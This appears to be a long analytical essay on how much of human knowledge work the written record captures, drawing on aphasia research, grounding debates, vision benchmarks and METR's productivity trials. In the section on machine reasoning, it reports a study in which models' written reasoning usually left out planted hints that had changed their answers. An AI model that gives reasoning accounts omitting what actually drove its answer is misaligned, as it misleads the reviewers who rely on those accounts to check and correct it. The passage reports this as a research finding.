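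Fedorenko and colleagues limit their conclusion to the forms of thought that researchers have tested. Adults who lose language might also still rely on abilities that language helped them build in childhood. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that deaf children who grow up with little or no language, sometimes for years, still learn mathematics and reason through chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late and the deprivation does a lot of harm. This shows that language isn't strictly necessary for these abilities, but the delays suggest that it helps. One of the studies they cite also found that the language network responds to pictures of events, though less than to sentences about the same events. People with aphasia understood the pictures just as well, so the network seems to be involved in understanding them but not necessary for it.

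Some people with aphasia still have inner speech, which complicates the argument. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a pilot study, most participants reported using inner speech often. One saw the words in his head, as if on a teleprompter. Someone who struggles to speak may still be thinking in words, so the argument has to rest on patients with the most severe aphasia, who have also lost grammar and comprehension.

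Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, rejects this view entirely. He draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art to argue that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. To fit the aphasia cases, though, this language would have to survive the loss of words and grammar. Such a language may exist, but it isn't the one that people write down and models train on, so it wouldn't support the record claim.

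This evidence rules out, fairly convincingly, the idea that all reasoning is silent speech. It shows little about the role of pictures, or of symbols such as numerals, which people can use without the language network.

### Riley's inference from brains to machines

In late 2025 Benjamin Riley used this research in "Large Language Mistake", an article for The Verge, to argue that since language and thought are separate, language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". He wrote that a person without language can still reason and fall in love, but that nothing is left of a language model without language. LeCun praised the article, and a federal court cited it within days.

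*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply on Substack, accepts the neuroscience but denies that the conclusion follows. It argues that separate networks in the brain don't show that language lacks the information the other networks produce. It adds that Fedorenko and colleagues themselves say language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and that language must resemble thought to reflect it.

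The reply is right about this. A mathematician's language network may be inactive while she finds a proof, but the proof she publishes still contains the mathematics. Riley's argument also seems to treat a language model as a copy of the brain's language network, but the only real basis for that is the word "language", which in the model's name describes what developers trained it on. If finding structure such as arithmetic in text helps the model predict that text, training will push the model to find it, whichever part of a human brain did the arithmetic.

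The stronger part of Riley's case is that fluency proves nothing about reasoning, since some people speak fluently even though their reasoning is damaged. But this only shows that reasoning has to be tested directly. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians couldn't, which is hard to do by emulating conversation. Riley also predicted that a model would be "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its training data. The proofs are weaker evidence against this prediction, because people had already stated the conjectures in an existing vocabulary.

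The reply goes wrong in concluding that because text carries some information about thought, it carries enough. It suggests that a sufficiently detailed description of cycling lets a reader infer what knowing how to ride involves. That may be true, but the neuroscience doesn't show how much of a thought can be recovered from what someone writes. The reply also reports an experiment with a parody paper in which the word "chicken" replaces every content word. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that the original was probably about image or video compression. But Claude could see numbers that looked like compression ratios and pixel sizes, and since the parody is famous, it may have read about it before.

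So the brain research does little to change the case for the record claim, except that the thought claim can't be used to support it. Someone still has to find out what people wrote down for each kind of work.

### Whether a machine has to think in words

Developers can now vary the medium of thought in a machine, which nobody can do with a person. A reasoning model normally writes out intermediate steps. At each step it computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to pick one token. That token is the next input, although the model can also look back at some of its earlier internal numbers. Write $h_t$ for the vector at step $t$, $x_{t+1}$ for the token the model picks, and $e(x_{t+1})$ for the numbers that represent this token. In Coconut, a method from Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta, the model skips the token and feeds the vector straight back in:

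$$\text{written steps: next input} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{internal steps: next input} = h_t.$$

A vector can hold much more information than a word. Hao's team used GPT-2, a small, old model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most 15.6 bits. The smallest version of GPT-2 has vectors of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold about 12,300 bits, though the model may use only part of that capacity.

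The team first released the results in December 2024 and presented them at a conference in 2025. On logic puzzles that required searching through many made-up facts, the version with internal steps got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for the version with written steps. It also used about 14 steps, while the other version wrote 49 tokens. The researchers found that a vector could represent several possible next moves at once, whereas a written step specifies only one. But on school mathematics problems, the version with written steps did better, getting 42.9% right compared with 34.1% for the internal version.

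Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion adjustable values that can run the same block of its network many times before producing a token. Its scores on reasoning tests improved as it repeated the block, up to about the amount of computation a model with 50 billion values would use. It didn't need special training on examples of written reasoning.

Coconut and Geiping's model are small, and the best-known reasoning models of 2025 wrote out their steps in text, which fits Rothschild's case for language. Models can also learn from the vast number of worked solutions people have published, none of which are written as vectors. But Coconut and Geiping's model suggest that words are useful but not necessary for machine reasoning, as seems to be true of human thought. Even a model that writes out its steps does most of its computing in vectors between one token and the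 next.

The written steps aren't a full account of that computing either, and they can leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

For most work, the quality of the output matters much more than whether the thinking behind it was in words, pictures or some other form. The form matters more when somebody has to check the reasons, as a building department does. A reviewer can't read reasoning done in vectors, and although they can read a written explanation, they can't be sure it gives the real reasons.

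### What would settle it

To revive the claim that people think in words, researchers would need to find a kind of reasoning that activates the language network in healthy people and that people with severe aphasia can't do, even when the instructions use no language. Fedorenko and colleagues know of no such reasoning.

The best test for machines would be to train two large models on the same text with the same computing power, let one reason in written steps and the other in vectors, and give both a few hundred real office tasks. A small difference in their results would mean that the choice between words and vectors hardly matters for automation. If the model with written steps did much better, words would matter more to machine reasoning than the small experiments suggest.

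Studying the gap between what people think and what they record requires an experiment on people, which could use Hurlburt's beeper. Researchers could give beepers to a few hundred loan officers and have them note what they were thinking at random moments while they decided on applications. They could then train one model on the files alone and another on the files plus the notes, and compare how well the two predict decisions on new applications. If the notes helped a lot, the files had been missing part of the officers' thinking that a few words could supply. If the notes didn't help but the predictions were already accurate, that would mean the files contained enough. If the predictions were poor with or without the notes, that would suggest that the officers couldn't put the missing part into words, or that the beeper went off at the wrong moments.

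## What can be learned about the physical world from text and pictures

The record claim is hardest to believe for knowledge that people get through their senses, such as what a rhinoceros looks like or how tight a bolt should feel. Desk work needs some of this knowledge too. For example, an engineer who has never touched wet concrete may still have to write instructions for the people who pour it. Descriptions and pictures seem to convey much of this knowledge, though they convey what a kind of thing is like better than the details of a particular one.

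### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry would lead to more characters you couldn't read, so you would never learn what any of them meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that people connect some words directly to things they can see and touch, then use those words to define others. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from a definition.

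Language models have no such starting words, yet they use language very well. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still argues that they have no grounding at all. He suggests that language on a very large scale may have constraints of its own that make their output coherent.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known form, a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. This works until the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller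 concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

Computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that informed people still disagree about how much grounding matters even for human meaning, so a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out meaning in a language model. She would rather compare the concepts of systems with and without grounding. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question being studied.

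The octopus had also read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read far more, including hunting stories and park rangers' advice about bears. A current model would give the islander sensible suggestions. Bender and Koller could say that the model still doesn't mean anything by them, and they may be right, but an islander facing a bear needs only the advice. For automation, it is more useful to find out what words don't convey about the physical world.

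### What people born blind know about hippos

People born blind are a good test of how much language can convey about sight, although they can also touch and hear, which a text-only model can't. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow for a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They measured how similar the two groups' piles were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe each feature, giving a higher score when people used few words and agreed on them.

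| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour when describing what animals look like. If they had learned this by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues think they mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has wings and feathers. But you can't infer that polar bears, swans and sheep are all white from knowing what kind of animal each one is.

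Their mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all of the sighted ones said skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, presumably because the other two are birds. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin because the scales are so fine.

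Blind people also understand more about colour than Locke expected. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes a later study from the same laboratory, in which blind people knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan note in *Learning about color from language* (2025) that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with "hot".

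In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The blind participants estimated more colours for a fairy tale book than for an instruction manual, and one explained that colours "grab a kid's attention". Their estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of sighted people, whose estimates correlated at 0.72 with each other.

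GPT-4, which Hauptman and colleagues describe as trained only on text, scored about 0.5 with both groups. Within pairs of objects, such as the book and the manual, the differences between GPT-4's estimates matched the differences between blind people's estimates fairly well, but weren't reliably related to the differences between sighted people's.

Language seems to be very good at conveying what kinds of things there are and what they are for, and much of their appearance follows from that. It is worse at conveying arbitrary details. A model has one advantage over a blind person here, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of text about polar bears and can retain the fact that they are white. But this only helps with things that many people have written about. If one valve in one factory is on the wrong side of a pipe, and nobody has written that down, the model can't infer it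 from what valves are for.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Models make a similar comparison possible on a larger scale. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of thousands of words on 18 scales with ratings that other researchers had collected from people. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movement, such as how much they experience it using their torso.

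People disagree about such questions too, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. This table shows on how many scales they found no clear evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Trained on images, according to Xu and colleagues | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
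| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All four models are old, but the order, with movement last, is what a believer in grounding would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

Images also seemed to help. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales closely related to sight. How closely a scale relates to sight explained about 70% of the variation in those gains, and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, perhaps because you can often see that something is rough.

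It is hard to say how much of this was due to images. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, fell short of the human standard on every scale for the senses and movement. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can close much of the same gap, although Xu and colleagues take this result as support for their conclusion. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues call their version, released in June 2023, text-only, while Xu and colleagues count a version they tested that May and June as trained on images.

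A low score may also mean that a model has the knowledge but uses it badly when giving ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's ratings for the senses and movement improved substantially after some extra training on human ratings. A few thousand ratings can't teach a model what the world feels like, so they probably helped it use what it had already learned from text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 newer models to list the properties of abstract concepts, a task that gives less guidance than a rating scale. The models' lists still drew on different kinds of experience than people's lists did.

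These tests all measure whether a model resembles people. A model could answer questions about torsos differently from people and still write a good safety manual, so the tests are more useful for suggesting where text provides little information than for predicting which jobs a model will fail at.

### Whether pictures and captions lead to the same place

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike, whether the models learned from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their reasoning is that these kinds of data all come from the same world, so a model that learns from enough of any one of them might end up representing that world in the same way. If this were completely true, the choice of modality would hardly matter, and the record claim would be much easier to defend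 for physical knowledge.

Testing this takes some care because two models never use the same internal numbers. Huh's team compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and used a vision model to find the ten pictures it represented most similarly to each one. They then used a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. For item $i$, the score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

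$$s_i = \frac{|N_i^{\text{image}} \cap N_i^{\text{text}}|}{k},$$

where $k$ is the length of each list, here ten. The average score is the measure of alignment. Huh's team found that it rose as language models got better.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, the average score for one pair of models was 0.135, which means the two lists shared between one and two items out of ten on average, compared with about a tenth of an item by chance. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Scores stayed stable for pairs of models that had both learned from the same modality.

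Koepke and colleagues explain the drop in agreement with an example about cars. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, and both models find it. In a huge collection, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they correspond to different pictures. When the researchers allowed longer lists of nearest matches in the larger collection, the agreement came back. So both models group cars with cars and dogs with dogs, but they organise the cars differently. The researchers also found that the benefit of better language models levels off with recent ones.

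Blind and sighted people agreed that birds have feathers and that most land mammals have fur, but they disagreed about which land mammals look alike.

Some of the agreement may come from the models' shared design rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other and found that untrained ones, whose internal numbers were still random, were even more alike than trained ones.

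The best recent evidence for the hypothesis is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which examines whether models also use their representations in the same way. For each word, the researchers found the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. The directions in one model were roughly a rotated copy of those in another. The researchers then took the direction for an object from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one region of a picture in a model that handles both images and text. The second model described the object as being in that region only.

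That is much more impressive than a similarity score, because the text-only model's representation worked in the other model. But it doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, because a word such as "dog" names a category, and they also found agreement on categories. A model can learn a great deal from text about what a crack in concrete is, but it still needs images of two particular cracks to judge which is wider.

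### Miscounting coffee mugs

Current models often misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they tried each question four times, they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families on average.

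Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and counting wrongly. People, by contrast, did better on the visual questions than on those about mathematics or language.

More reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, the share of problem families it always got right fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic problems and by 3 points for vision problems.

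The 73% figure doesn't show how often models make visual mistakes at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the final questions included an image. But other tests also point to perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 62% of the counting questions on every attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) put 53% of failures down to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. (Most of the rest were failures to infer something that the picture only implied.)

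One possible cause is the way models encode images. Let $V$ be the picture, $Z$ the numbers that the encoder makes from it, and $Y$ the right answer. If the model can see the picture only through $Z$, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;V),$$

which means that the encoded version can't tell the model more about the answer than the picture itself does. If the encoder loses the gap between two mugs, no amount of reasoning afterwards will bring it back. This would explain why reasoning helps so little. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, found pairs of clearly different pictures that a popular encoder turned into nearly the same numbers, and models that relied on it often got questions about those pictures wrong.

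The encoder is probably only part of the explanation. About half of the unreliability in Humanity's First Exam came from questions that a model sometimes got right, so the necessary detail may often have reached the model. But some of those correct answers may have been guesses. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, and a model that can't tell whether an image shows four mugs or five will sometimes guess the right number.

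Training data could be another cause. People write captions for readers who can see the picture, so they rarely mention that there are seven mugs or that the third one is behind the jug. Training on such captions does little to teach a model to count. The lack of interaction could matter too. Someone counting keys on a ring can point at each one or spread them out, whereas the models had to answer from a single picture without any tools.

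Kelly and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other, but the speed of improvement suggests that static images aren't the main limit. GPT-6 Astra was always right on 74% of the vision families, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 90%. Claude Fable improved from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2.

Models can be better than people at some spatial judgments. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered about 86% of questions about which objects were near each other, compared with 71% for people, though the two didn't answer exactly the same questions. When something in the scene moved, people often kept giving the answer that had been right before. The models had no special components for handling three dimensions, so a system that learns from text and flat pictures can gain at least some spatial knowledge.

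### What a photograph leaves out

A photograph doesn't record depth directly. An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ from a simple camera makes an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{d},$$

where $f$ depends on the camera. If you double both the object's height and its distance, you get the same image. People usually solve this with knowledge from elsewhere. If there is a door in the picture, you know roughly how tall it is, so you can work out how far away it is. Text is full of such knowledge, and a second photograph from another angle often settles the matter anyway.

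A photograph also leaves out time. A single photo of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Video does, but a model trained on video may still not learn the rules that govern how things move. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained video generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding. The generators predicted the motion almost perfectly when the sizes and speeds were within the range they had trained on, but did badly outside it. They seemed to be copying the most similar training video instead of learning the law of motion. In one test, where each colour had appeared with only one shape in training, a ball in the squares' colour tended to turn into a square.

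Those models were small by today's standards, and V-JEPA 2 did learn enough from video to plan a robot arm's movements. But a text model can get the law of motion from any physics textbook, in a form that works at every speed. Video seems to be a slow way to learn general laws that people have already written down. It is more useful for learning things that people see all the time but don't bother to describe, such as how a wet cardboard box sags when someone picks it up.

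Force is harder, because even video doesn't show it. Suppose a beam rests on supports at both ends and someone puts a weight on the middle. If the beam has length $L$ and bending stiffness $B$, and the weight pushes down with force $F$, the middle sinks by

$$\delta = \frac{F L^3}{48B}.$$

A video can show a beam's deflection $\delta$ and length $L$, but these give only the ratio of the force $F$ to the bending stiffness $B$. A heavy weight can bend a stiff beam as much as a light weight bends a flexible one. To find the force, you also need the stiffness, which an engineer can calculate from the steel grade and dimensions written on the drawings.

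Office workers can rely on text and pictures for physical problems because engineers long ago expressed most of the important forces as numbers. A bolt looks the same whether it is properly tight or about to snap, but the specification gives the right torque and a torque wrench can measure it. Text and pictures are not enough where people go by feel and nobody takes a measurement, as when a mechanic senses that a thread is starting to strip. Even video of a thousand mechanics doing this would not record what they felt.

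### Telling a missing sense from a badly used one

When a model gets something wrong about the physical world, its inputs may have lacked the information it needed, or it may have used them badly. Researchers could find out which by collecting questions that experts can answer on site, then having other experts answer them using only the photographs, video and documents the model was given. If those experts also fail, the inputs are missing something, and a better model of the same kind probably won't help much.

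Humanity's First Exam tested people on its questions with only what a model would be given. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions, and about 80% of their answers were right. Kelly and colleagues kept a question and its close variants only if at least three of the four had solved it. So when a model gets one of the remaining picture questions wrong, the picture probably contained the answer and the model failed to extract it.

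When a model fails a visual task that people can do, researchers could give it an exact written list of the objects and their positions. If it still fails, the problem is its reasoning. If it succeeds, they could train a small separate network to find the answer in the image encoder's output. If that network succeeds, the encoder kept the detail but the rest of the model didn't use it. If the network fails even with plenty of training examples, the encoder has probably lost the detail.

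A model might also see badly because its training lacked touch or movement, even when the picture contains the answer. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model further on labelled pictures and another, for the same amount, on handling real objects. If the first copy caught up with people, it would not have needed touch or movement to learn to see. If only the second did, pictures alone would be a poor way to learn to see, at least with current training methods.

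Damaged concrete would be a good first test of what photographs can capture. Inspectors could photograph a few hundred slabs and then tap each one to find where the layers have separated. If neither models nor experienced inspectors could find the damage in the photographs, someone would still have to tap the slabs on site.

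## Whether unwritten know-how can be recovered

An inspector who has tapped concrete for thirty years knows things that are in no report, and many office workers have unwritten knowledge too. A machine could still get some of this knowledge by finding traces of it in records that people kept for other reasons, learning it on the job from files and colleagues, or rediscovering it by trial and error. All three methods seem to work to some extent, and they work best where somebody records the results or can measure them quickly.

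### What the best support workers typed

The clearest evidence that records can contain know-how nobody has stated comes from customer support. A software company introduced an AI assistant that read its support workers' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers got the assistant at different times, so the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

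The study covered 5,179 people. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, the assistant particularly helped newer and less skilled workers but didn't significantly help the most skilled. On average, people solved about 14% more problems per hour with it, and novices about 34% more.

The assistant's developer had trained a language model on old chats, along with data on how they turned out, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. So nobody had to interview the best workers about their methods. Suppose they had a habit of asking when a fault started before suggesting anything, and had never thought about why. The question would appear in their chats, and those chats would tend to end sooner. A model that has seen enough of them can estimate, for a customer's message $x$ and a possible reply $a$, the probability

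$$P(\text{solved} \mid x, a),$$

and favour replies for which it is high. (This can go wrong. If good workers also like to say "no worries", the model may take that for part of the cure.)

Other results fit this explanation. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with six months' experience who didn't. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. When the assistant broke down, people who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from it. The assistant also helped novices more than the best workers, whereas it should have helped both about equally if it had only saved typing.

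The best workers probably gained little because the assistant was mostly suggesting their own methods back to them. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the assistant as a "knowledge equaliser" that improved the performance of the weakest workers but not the best. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which a worker might not have seen before but which had come up often enough in the company's chats for the model to learn from.

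Support chats are close to an ideal case for recovering know-how, though. Nearly everything the worker learns about the customer arrives as text, the company keeps all of it, and the result is known within minutes or days. A loan officer who telephones an applicant's employer leaves a much smaller record. Users' opinions are also weak evidence of how much know-how a tool passes on. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a survey in which 77% of support workers at the Chinese company Alibaba said AI suggestions made them faster and about two thirds said the suggestions improved their work, but people could say both of a good set of templates.

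### Sixteen developers and their own code

Large software projects are a harder case, because they are full of decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

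They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Developers often complained that the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge of the code. One said it didn't know that a certain line had to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility", meaning the program still had to work with something older. Another said it acted like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places.

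Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this one. The others were the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, and the AI's unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions). So the trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown was due to missing knowledge. But AI did seem to slow developers down more on kinds of task they knew well, and they found it more useful for unfamiliar work. For example, it found a test function that one developer hadn't known existed in his own project.

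*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), another METR paper, gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with a codebase helps. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The ratio overstates how much unwritten knowledge helps, because the contractors spent some of that time reading code that anybody could read.

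It also makes METR's best-known measure harder to apply to ordinary jobs. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time, and METR mostly uses tasks that need no knowledge of a particular project. METR (2026) estimated this length at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a very wide margin of error. If the contractors' ratio applied, somebody who knew the code might need only 16 to 58 minutes for the same work. Models have improved a lot since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the improvement is getting harder to measure.

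### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks from the trial for this reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore probably underestimates how much AI helps.

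METR has also tried two cheaper methods. It used an AI judge to estimate how long its own staff's AI-assisted tasks would have taken an experienced engineer without AI (METR, 2026), and it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026).

| When | Method | Time taken with AI, compared with no AI | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Trial, 16 developers | 19% more (range 2 to 39% more) | Small trial, old tools |
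| From August 2025 | Trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | Developers held back tasks that suit AI |
| From August 2025 | Trial, 47 new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | Developers held back tasks that suit AI |
| January 2026 | AI judge, 5,305 transcripts from 7 staff | 33 to 92% less | Some tasks weren't worth doing without AI |
| February–April 2026 | Survey, 349 people | 67% less (median) | People overestimated badly in 2025 |

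The people surveyed thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, much less than it had raised their speed. METR suggests that people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. It looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold. It could check the published work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

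METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate as a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

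Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for individual researchers. She assumes that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, and that progress depends equally on researchers' labour $L$ and the computing power $C$ they have for experiments:

$$\text{progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

If $C$ hasn't changed, $L$ must have risen by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at a factor of about 12.

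Even if that is too high by a factor of three, unwritten knowledge hasn't stopped AI from helping people who know their own work extremely well. But the AI may not have acquired their knowledge. A developer who knows about the weird case of backwards compatibility can tell the AI to leave that line alone, and both work faster. Automation depends more on what the AI can do without help from anyone who knows the code.

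There is less evidence on this. METR (2025) gave an AI agent some tasks from the first trial to do alone. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. Some of its failures, such as breaking style rules and leaving out documentation, did not depend on hidden knowledge. By 2026, AI agents at the payments company Stripe were producing more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field. So a lot of code written by AI alone is now good enough to accept, at least when people choose the tasks and check the results.

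The same review describes less encouraging data on 22,000 developers, collected up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Writing more code would explain more bugs per developer, but not more incidents per change. Those could come from missing local knowledge, or from reviewers being too rushed to read everything properly.

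Longer context and memory ought to help. A model's context is the material it can work with at one time. At about 10 tokens per line, a project of 1.1 million lines comes to 11 million tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold less than a tenth of it. But an AI agent can search for the parts it needs, and it can also search old discussions, which may well mention the weird case. Memory means notes the agent keeps from one session to the next, so a developer who has explained the weird case once doesn't need to explain it again.

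Context and memory both help with what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't. They help only once the knowledge is in a file or somebody notices a mistake and explains it. METR's studies didn't vary context or memory separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap these two have closed. The gap seems smaller than in early 2025, but better models could account for most of that change.

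### Learning from results instead of records

Experts often got their know-how by trying things and seeing what happened, and a machine can do the same. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Strong players often can't explain why a move feels right, but AlphaGo Zero learned without their explanations or records of their games.

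David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that AI in general will develop the same way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". They also argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). The Decoder connects their view to Sutton's earlier essay on the "bitter lesson", that methods which use a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that build in people's own ideas.

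Silver and Sutton want an AI system's rewards to come from what happens in the world, not from a person's opinion of a plan. For example, a system that suggests cake recipes should learn from whether people liked the cake. If it learns from an expert who only reads the recipes, it can never find a method that works for reasons the expert doesn't know. A system that learned from results would need much less from the written record.

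The difficulty is how many results a system needs. Suppose one way of handling a client succeeds 55% of the time and another 60%, written $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, you need to try each method about

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

times, or about 1,500. A coding system can run 3,000 tests in an afternoon. A firm that takes on 30 clients a year would need a century. It could learn faster by pooling results with other firms, but then it would learn less about its own clients.

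| Work | What shows whether it was good | Usual wait | What the result misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or formal proof | Tests pass, or a proof checker accepts it | Seconds to hours | Whether other people can maintain or use it |
| Support chat | The customer's problem is solved | Minutes to days | Fairly little |
| Loan | The borrower repays | Years | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
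| Choice of manuscripts | Sales and reviews | A year or more | How the rejected books would have done |
| Structural design | The building stands up | Decades | How close it came to failing |

Simulations can shorten the wait. A structural engineer's computer model predicts the stress in a beam within minutes, and an AI could try thousands of beams. But an engineer like Kevin, who made his model fit an answer he already trusted, has to choose the model's assumptions. The simulation can't test those assumptions, so somebody has to compare its results with real buildings.

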